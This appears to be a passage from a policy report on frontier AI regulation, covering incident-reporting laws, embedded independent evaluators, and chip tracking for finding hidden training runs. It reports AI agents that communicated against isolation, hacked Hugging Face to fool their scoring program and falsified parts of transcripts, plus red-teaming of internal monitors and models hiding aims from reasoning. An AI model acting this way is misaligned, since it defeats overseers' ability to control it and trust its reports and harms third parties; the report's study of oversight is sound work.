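4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* mentions, evading its developer's control.

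New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same plan. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences minor but meaningful. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register with the state, so the regulator does not have to work out whom the law covers. Illinois also allows 72 hours. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. This stops a company from delaying its report until it finishes an internal investigation.

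The annual audit is the new part of the Illinois law. It starts in January 2028, and the developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. Lawyers differ on what the developer must then disclose. Skadden expects it to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a published high-level summary, with the report going to the state on request. If the state does have to request the report, it will need a way to tell when to do so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is modest for companies of this size.

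The European Union relies more on documents submitted to regulators than on publication. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice specifies the details for companies that sign it, including how quickly they must report each kind of incident.

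| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Fullest duties apply to | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same group | Much the same group | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Published | Safety framework and a report with each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus a version of the audit | A summary of training data; most safety documents go to the regulator |
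| What counts as an incident | Catastrophic harm, injury after theft or loss of control, some deception of the developer | Close to California's | Close to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment, disrupted infrastructure; the code adds serious cyber breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

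The start date for New York comes from AI Law Tracker, a compliance website.

### The record so far

These laws passed partly because they require little that the big companies were not already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, considers this a strength and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

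*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, is also broadly favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to avoid choosing between early rules that may be bad and late rules that may come after the damage. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and lets the government check what they say. But the report recommends that California do more to check, with more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. It leaves several practical questions to the state, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from the rest.

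Outsiders can't yet tell very much about how well incident reporting works, because reports to OES are exempt from California's public records law and the office's first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is not due until 2027. The best evidence so far comes from incidents that became public some other way.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the most serious known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said hundreds of AI agents had worked together on the break-in. It was one of dozens of "loss-of-control" incidents that developers disclosed within a few months, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

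This incident is close to what SB 53 was meant to cover, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold for reporting. Under the law's definition, a serious break-in at another company that injures no one and costs less than a billion dollars could qualify only under the clause on deception. That clause would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Because the models were being tested at the time, OpenAI's lawyers could also have argued about what the test was meant to provoke. OpenAI would have been the first to judge all these points.

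The public knows about these incidents largely because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but a regulator can't count on every company doing the same, especially just before a share sale or a big launch. A high reporting threshold also leaves out near misses. A regulator would learn something useful from a model that escapes a test without doing damage, but SB 53 mostly requires companies to report an escape only after someone is hurt.

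### What happens inside the company

The Hugging Face incident began with a model in internal testing, and the reporting laws are weakest on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. A developer's staff often work with model versions that have fewer safeguards than the public one, including "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. They may also let a model start training runs, which no customer could do.

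Kwon and Casper found that the laws are often unclear about whether they cover internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention it, but their duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a word neither law defines. The EU Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A company whose main business is AI research might interpret that exemption broadly. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no way to enforce its rules on a model that was never released outside the company.

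Another weakness is that assessments are made at a single moment. An internal model can change continuously, whereas a public model changes in distinct versions, partly because customers dislike surprises. Under SB 53 a developer could assess a model in January, then train it further, connect it to other models and let it run experiments before the next quarterly summary. The law does not specify which of these changes would require an earlier update. In Europe a material change in a model's abilities requires a new assessment, but the developer decides which changes are material.

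Finally, regulators have few independent ways to find out what companies are doing. Outsiders can learn about a public model from complaints, news stories and studies by outside researchers, but an internal model produces nothing they can see. SB 53's quarterly summaries help, but they contain the company's conclusions about risk without the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper point out that the problem is circular, because a regulator needs information to know what information to demand.

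Employees can tell regulators about problems that developers do not report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects employees who tell a regulator or their employer about violations of the law or catastrophic risks that endanger the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across a problem might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group in this way and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The RAISE Act had no whistleblower protection when Kwon and Casper examined it. Illinois protects employees and requires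 confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### California's proposed AB 1

On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would rewrite SB 53 with these gaps in mind. Newsom's administration had published a report on the subject three weeks earlier. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release from the Governor of California (2026), lists the report's main recommendations: safety standards set by the state rather than the companies, independent checks throughout training and use, wider incident reporting, and powers to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. Some of these measures were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, though he still says the veto was right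 at the time.

AB 1 would cover more models. In *RTFB*, a reading of the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the compute threshold would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, so the model in the worked example above would now count as a frontier model in California as well as in Europe. The test for a large developer would be whether it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of how much revenue it has. This would cover well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. The $100 million threshold is a tenth of the figure Ball and Ramakrishnan used in their example.

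The bill would count more events as incidents, expressly including loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. It would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in itself. If the bill keeps SB 53's list of causes, such as a model evading human control, the lower threshold would not make every accident involving AI reportable.

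Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident to the government. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have to tell an authority within one hour. An hour is not long enough to find out what a model has done, so early reports would often be incomplete and sometimes wrong. A regulator would have to let companies correct these reports without punishment, or their lawyers would spend the hour limiting what they disclosed.

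The bill would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before release. Large developers would have to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state. This is a notable change, because in Illinois the company hires its own auditor. OES would gain the power to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protection.

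California's attorney general is a co-sponsor of AB 1, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Mowshowitz found several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who publicly welcomed the bill, though not on behalf of their companies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports amending it and wants it to cover more companies. Lawmakers can take AB 1 forward when they return in January 2027. The bill may still change a good deal, and even Mowshowitz, who strongly supports it, expects its authors to fix technical problems first. A stricter bill, SB 27, would slow development directly.

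### Cost and paperwork

The most common objection to these laws is that there are too many of them. Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, warns that an AI company could in theory face 51 different laws on the same activity, each with its own definitions and deadlines, and that start-ups would suffer most. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, add that a few large states are imposing costly rules on the whole country.

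So far the frontier laws have been more alike than this suggests. Phillips-Robins and Singer described California and New York as converging overwhelmingly, and Illinois then copied most of the same duties. A company can write and publish one framework for all three states. The remaining differences are a nuisance, particularly for reporting incidents, where a developer might have 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another, but it can work to the shortest deadline. AB 1 would move California away from the others again, at least until the other states followed.

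These laws mostly exclude start-ups, since few of them train models above 10^26 FLOP and fewer still have $500 million in revenue. AB 1 is a partial exception, because some of its duties would apply to anyone who trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, regardless of spending. For a company with a research budget over $100 million, the cost of writing reports is hardly a serious threat to innovation. Evaluators and emergency orders could be much more expensive and could also cause delays.

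Mowshowitz thinks the related charge of regulatory capture is backwards, because the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and would put them at a disadvantage. He is right about the direct effects, but large companies could still shape the details later, when officials write the standards and fewer people are watching.

A single federal law would deal with the patchwork more directly. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, proposes one for a few well-resourced developers, who would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule by meeting the federal standard. The federal government would regularly receive confidential information about internal models and how far AI research had been automated. This would cut duplicate paperwork and give one regulator more complete information than any state has now. Congress has not passed such a law, and a draft now in circulation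 would suspend state rules on model development for three years.

Paperwork also burdens the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that broad reporting requirements would use up officials' attention and technical skill, which are scarcer than money. AB 1 would cover more developers and more kinds of incident, and require much faster reports, all at once. OES might receive a correct warning within the hour but not read it in time if it could not tell which reports were urgent.

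## Placing independent evaluators inside the companies

A reporting law depends on what a company notices and writes down. An embedded evaluator, who has roughly the access of an employee, can look for what the company missed. Developers began trying this in 2026, mostly by inviting METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR found real problems, but the companies decided what it could look at and how much of that the public could read.

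### What a test from outside misses

Testing a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) through an external interface is a reasonable way to find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Such testing provides much less information about what the model might do inside the company, because that also depends on which machines the model can reach, what work staff give it and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

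If a developer built a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test, the copy would soon be out of date because internal systems change so often, as Charnock and colleagues point out. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether the copy had ever been accurate.

Figures that a company reports honestly can still be misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. An evaluator inside the company could have asked what the figure excluded.

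Some evidence also disappears before the model is finished. During training, a model may learn to pursue a hidden aim while appearing to follow instructions, and then learn to keep any sign of this out of its written reasoning. An evaluator who examined checkpoints throughout the training run might catch a change that may not be visible in the last one.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first trial took place in March 2026. *Updates* records that a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that watch and restrict Anthropic's internal AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. METR said some of the vulnerabilities would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's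 systems, which is good evidence for working on site.

One person could cover only part of the monitoring. In its published account, METR doesn't mention testing what happened after an alert, such as whether it reached a human reviewer in time to prevent harm. The trial was a one-off, with only tentative plans for a follow-up. Charnock and colleagues also found no formal procedure that METR could use if Anthropic declined to fix something.

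METR also ran a broader exercise that spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered a long questionnaire. This exercise covered four companies instead of one, but relied more on what they chose to tell METR.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate what the agents had done and why. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had been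 taking a cybersecurity test, and many had unwittingly been given impossible tasks. They cooperated to find ways to fool the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The team planned to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI asked them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts (records of what one agent did and reasoned), which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they got 1,196, chosen with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The researchers also spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth.

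OpenAI set the questions and the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July. That left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI published its own account the same day, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a 37-page report. METR had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims.

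The team also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The team could read what the model had done but could not rerun it to see how easily it would do the same again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires, among other things, being able to run every model involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

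The most awkward limitation was that three people had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages in total, which the team could only spot-check. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR did not catch it lying about the transcripts but could not rule out that it had. Some of the evidence was also suspect, because agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

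METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, and that is probably right. A regulator would face the same problem every day. It could use a different developer's model to read the transcripts, although the company under investigation might object to having a rival's model process them.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes another, overlapping exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested the company's monitoring for three weeks. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a private 61-page report. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affect its live safeguards. An evaluator still at the company could have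 checked this, but METR has not, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

### What the companies have offered since

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

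Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, sensibly noted that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

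Placing six evaluators with no set end date is a big advance over placing one for three weeks, but the arrangement is still voluntary for Anthropic.

### What evaluators would examine

Charnock and colleagues have the most detailed plan for turning these visits into a regular system. It covers what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems.

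Evaluators would start with the risks of internal use, focusing on three areas. The first is the monitoring of agents. They would check whether it covers the activity that matters, recognises harmful behaviour and alerts a reviewer quickly enough. METR has already shown that outsiders can test much of this, though the results go out of date as the monitoring changes.

Second, evaluators would assess what stops an agent if monitoring fails. They would check whether agents can get out of their restricted environments, and whether agents hold passwords or computing power that their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of such an assessment. Companies may resist one because a description of their defences would also help an attacker.

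The third is alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the aims its developer intends. Evaluators would examine checkpoints during training as well as models already in use. They would also assess whether the developer's methods are likely to work on the models it will have three, six and twelve months later. This might be the most valuable of the three, because it could give a warning before a dangerous model exists. It also needs evaluators as skilled as the company's senior researchers, with access to the most sensitive material.

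The plan treats these areas as a minimum. Later assessments could cover how a company protects its model weights (the model's parameters) and whether it obeys limits on the pace of development. A law setting such limits would be hard to enforce without evaluators inside the company to check compliance.

Evaluators can get information from systems, people and documents. Testing a live system shows whether a safeguard works, but it can set off false alarms or disrupt other work. Staff know about problems that nobody has written down, although they may speak less freely with an evaluator in the room, or move the conversation elsewhere. Documents let evaluators check how a company reached its claims. The recommendation is that evaluators use all three sources, compare what they find, and have the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would grant further requests by default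 and give a reason whenever it refused.

### How long they stay

A fixed-length visit is easy to plan and therefore easy for a company to accept, but nobody knows how long the work will take until they have seen the systems, as the OpenAI investigation showed. A flexible visit, which ends when the evaluators have answered an agreed set of questions, avoids this problem but is harder to staff and can lead to arguments about when to stop. With either kind, the company may introduce several new models between visits.

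If evaluators make separate visits and the company decides when, it may invite them when it expects good results. A fixed schedule, like an annual audit, gives staff time to prepare, and visits triggered by an incident still depend on the company to report it. Surprise visits avoid these problems but are hard to arrange when each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

Because of these gaps, Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous access, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. As a stopgap, they suggest regular visits of flexible length, with extra visits when something important happens. Evaluators who already have desks and working accounts can begin an inquiry at any time without notice. They can also check whether a repair still works a month later.

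Continuous access costs more because the company has to supply engineers, lawyers and security staff to support the evaluators. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Some of their work might save the company effort elsewhere, for example on the internal risk summaries that California already requires. Evaluators who spend months in a company's office may also grow too sympathetic to the company. The proposed remedy is to have colleagues based elsewhere periodically review their findings.

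### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers may object that evaluators could leak their secrets. Evaluators inside a company would see more than remote testers do, and might overhear conversations about unrelated projects. The usual protections are company-owned laptops, logs of what each person opens, a ban on taking copies away, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues observe that an evaluator bound by a waiting period may pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

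Working on site may well be safer for model weights and other files than deep remote access, which means sending credentials over the internet. A thief who stole those credentials might be able to copy the weights or remove safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

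Ideas are harder to protect than files on a laptop, because an evaluator who has learned how one company trains its models can't leave that knowledge behind, and METR works with several competitors at once. A company could reasonably ask for different people at each developer, if the evaluating organization had enough staff.

Legal exposure is a more serious obstacle to voluntary schemes. Evaluators may find that a safeguard failed after the company had publicly vouched for it, and a court might order them to hand over their notes. In a similar case, a US court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators may create evidence for people who want to sue it, a risk its rivals can avoid by refusing evaluators.

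A contract can reduce the problem. The evaluators can agree to warn the company of any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. In return, the company can promise not to sue them for honest testing within the agreed limits. The contract should also preserve their right to act as whistleblowers. But it can't guarantee that embarrassing findings stay out of court, and such a guarantee would conflict with the purpose of having evaluators.

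### What the public gets to read

Evaluators could publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. The first two protect secrets best but tell the public almost nothing, and a bare statement may reassure people when it shouldn't. A summary gives conclusions that readers must take on trust. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive material but not remove a finding just because it looked bad. Evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would publish its own reply, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for rejecting the others.

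The actual terms have been more restrictive. OpenAI let METR describe the broad scope and terms of its investigation, but could redact any other non-public information. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. Anthropic had a complete veto under an earlier style of agreement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that the company could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, though it did neither.

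METR's first major assessment after the October announcement is a better test because it dealt with information that Anthropic badly wanted to protect, about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

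METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could see that METR and Anthropic disagreed on an important question, but the redactions kept them from judging who was right.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this is a bigger problem for AI than for accounting. When a financial auditor says a company met a standard, most people know roughly what that means. But AI evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so their verdicts rest heavily on personal judgement. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that other researchers need to see the evidence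 for the field to develop real standards.

Anthropic's reason for redacting has some merit, however. Publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make the race faster, which people who worry about the pace of development should not want. A regulator could read the full version while the public reads a redacted one. Outside researchers would still not get everything Cotra wants them to have, but someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator could examine the evidence.

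### When a company ignores a warning

Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators report their findings first to a named senior employee responsible for safety. Publication may be too slow for an urgent problem and too drastic for a minor one. The employee might play down bad news or lack the power to act on it, so serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. Boards can also be reluctant to interrupt profitable work, so the last resort would be a government body, which might have legal powers to investigate and require fixes.

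The immediate recommendations provide for escalation only as far as the board. Charnock and colleagues also want the most serious cases escalated to government, but expect this to be hard to arrange while companies can decline to take part. The voluntary system is therefore weakest in those cases, when a regulator would need it most.

### Depending on an invitation

An evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to soften its criticism. METR acknowledged this in a footnote to the OpenAI report. It said that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, that it was aware it might discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

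Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

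The last point is the strongest. Money seems to be less of a problem, since METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI for that work, and METR says on its website that AI companies also provide access and computing for its other research. A company could have some influence over an organisation that depends on it in this way without threatening anyone. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public suggests that the influence has limits.

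In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The reader thought the law should require this after sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not offer it voluntarily.

### When the state appoints the evaluator

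Governments already place their own inspectors in nuclear plants and the largest banks, and California's AB 1 would let the state assign evaluators to large AI developers. A government short of experts could well hire existing evaluators such as METR, which already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Government assignment would mainly change what happens when the evaluator and the company disagree.

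The law would require companies to give evaluators access, so a company that disliked the findings could not end the arrangement. The regulator would also decide what the evaluators investigate. At OpenAI, the regulator could have had them examine the later attack on the company's own systems and the plans for preventing another. It could also have ordered the company to keep the main model available for testing under guard.

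Requiring every large developer to host evaluators would also remove the disadvantage of cooperating, since no developer could refuse evaluation to avoid creating awkward evidence. The evaluators could send the regulator a full report on the day they found a serious problem, without first negotiating the wording with the company.

METR praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming, but employees might be much less so with someone who could start an enforcement case, and companies would probably send lawyers to more of the interviews. These risks are a good reason to protect employees who speak honestly and to let companies correct small faults without a fine, but perhaps not to leave the evaluations voluntary.

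A regulator that collected files from every frontier developer would also become an attractive target for spies. It could reduce this risk by leaving most of the evidence on the companies' premises, where its evaluators could read it. The files it did keep would need an exemption from public records laws, like the one that already covers incident reports in California. The regulator could not send evaluators to a project it did not know about.

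## Measuring computing power and finding undeclared projects

A company can hide a project from its regulator, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which somebody has to buy, house, power and cool. A regulator that knew where these chips were, and roughly what they were being used for, could find undeclared projects. This works best for the largest training runs. It gets harder every year as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and it does little about models that people can download or copy.

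### Why chips are the easiest thing to count

People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the general case for regulating AI through chips, and later proposals build on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks in chip production. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

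Large training runs also tend to use chips in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The usual unit for counting them is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 and its share of the supporting equipment draw about a kilowatt. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs roughly 100 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they manage 40% of the peak (their utilisation). For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips,

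time = 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 580 days, and the model would probably be out of date before training ended. Training a model of this size at a competitive speed therefore requires a very large number of chips.

### Registering chips and data centres

The simplest measure is a register in which owners would record which AI chips they have and where, and which they would update whenever a chip changed owners. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought a government could set one up in less than a year. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations.

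A register that owners fill in themselves depends on their honesty. A regulator can check the entries for new chips at the source, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The regulator could record each chip when it leaves the factory and again when it reaches a data centre, and investigate any that don't arrive.

Older chips are a bigger problem, because millions are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Locating the chips is harder still, since Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of them.

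Fast growth in computing capacity makes these gaps less serious. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, capacity installed over the next twelve months would make up about 60% of the total by the end of that period, and a register that covered only new chips would soon cover most of the world's capacity. But the old chips could still support a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A million H100s in one place could do 10^26 operations in three days.

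Chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange signals with servers at known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make another computer impersonate the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government. In late 2024 they estimated that a secure version was at least two years away. Two years have now passed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes hardware controls as "unevenly mature in practice".

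### Knowing who rents the chips

Many developers rent chips by the hour from cloud providers. A register would list the provider as the chips' owner, but not the customer using them. Know-your-customer rules, which banks already follow, would fill this gap. Cloud providers would confirm who each customer was and who controlled it, ask large customers what they intended to do, and tell the regulator when any customer's use passed a set amount.

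These checks need no new technology, because providers already measure use to bill their customers. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $140 million, a bill that would be hard to overlook.

A careful customer could split the work among several providers and use a different company name with each. To notice this, the regulator would have to combine the providers' reports and know who owned the companies. Some of the biggest providers also train their own models, so they would be checking themselves. Customer checks remain a proposal, and Koopmanschap and Barten found them in only two of the eight treaty plans.

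### Checking what the chips are doing

Once a regulator knows where the chips are, it can use compute accounting to check how they are used. As Scher and Thiergart describe this method, the operator keeps a log of its chips' activity and the regulator verifies as much of the log as it can. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours could not add up to a forbidden training run.

Suppose a site runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, which provides 72 million chip-hours, slightly more than a 10^26 run needs. If the regulator verifies 95% of them, 3.6 million remain unverified, and the operator would need about 19 months to accumulate enough for a secret run of that size. A company with twenty such sites could do the run in a month if it could combine the unverified hours efficiently. The regulator therefore has to add up the unverified hours across all of a company's sites and, under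 a treaty, across all of a country's sites.

A log that the operator writes is an unverified claim, like the monthly compute reports that California's SB 27 would require. Regulators could check the log's accuracy in several ways.

**Electricity.** A regulator can already compare the log with the site's power use. This would expose an operator that reported chips as idle while running them at full power. Power use reveals much less about what busy chips are doing, since chips that answer customers' questions also use a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work by its power use if the operator was trying to disguise it. They think it might be feasible if the regulator could inspect the code for a while to learn the normal power use of each kind of work.

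**Network traffic.** Chips that train a model together exchange very large updates to its parameters, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart especially favor limiting the connections between chips. An operator might link 128 chips to one another at high speed but give the group a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers, but it would be of little use in a large training run. This should need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code. The limit is meant to prevent the operator from switching those chips to training whenever it wants.

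*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less restrictive approach, which is to record all data entering and leaving a cluster of chips as raw evidence of what the cluster did. Someone would still have to determine from the record whether the declared work was genuine and whether it was allowed.

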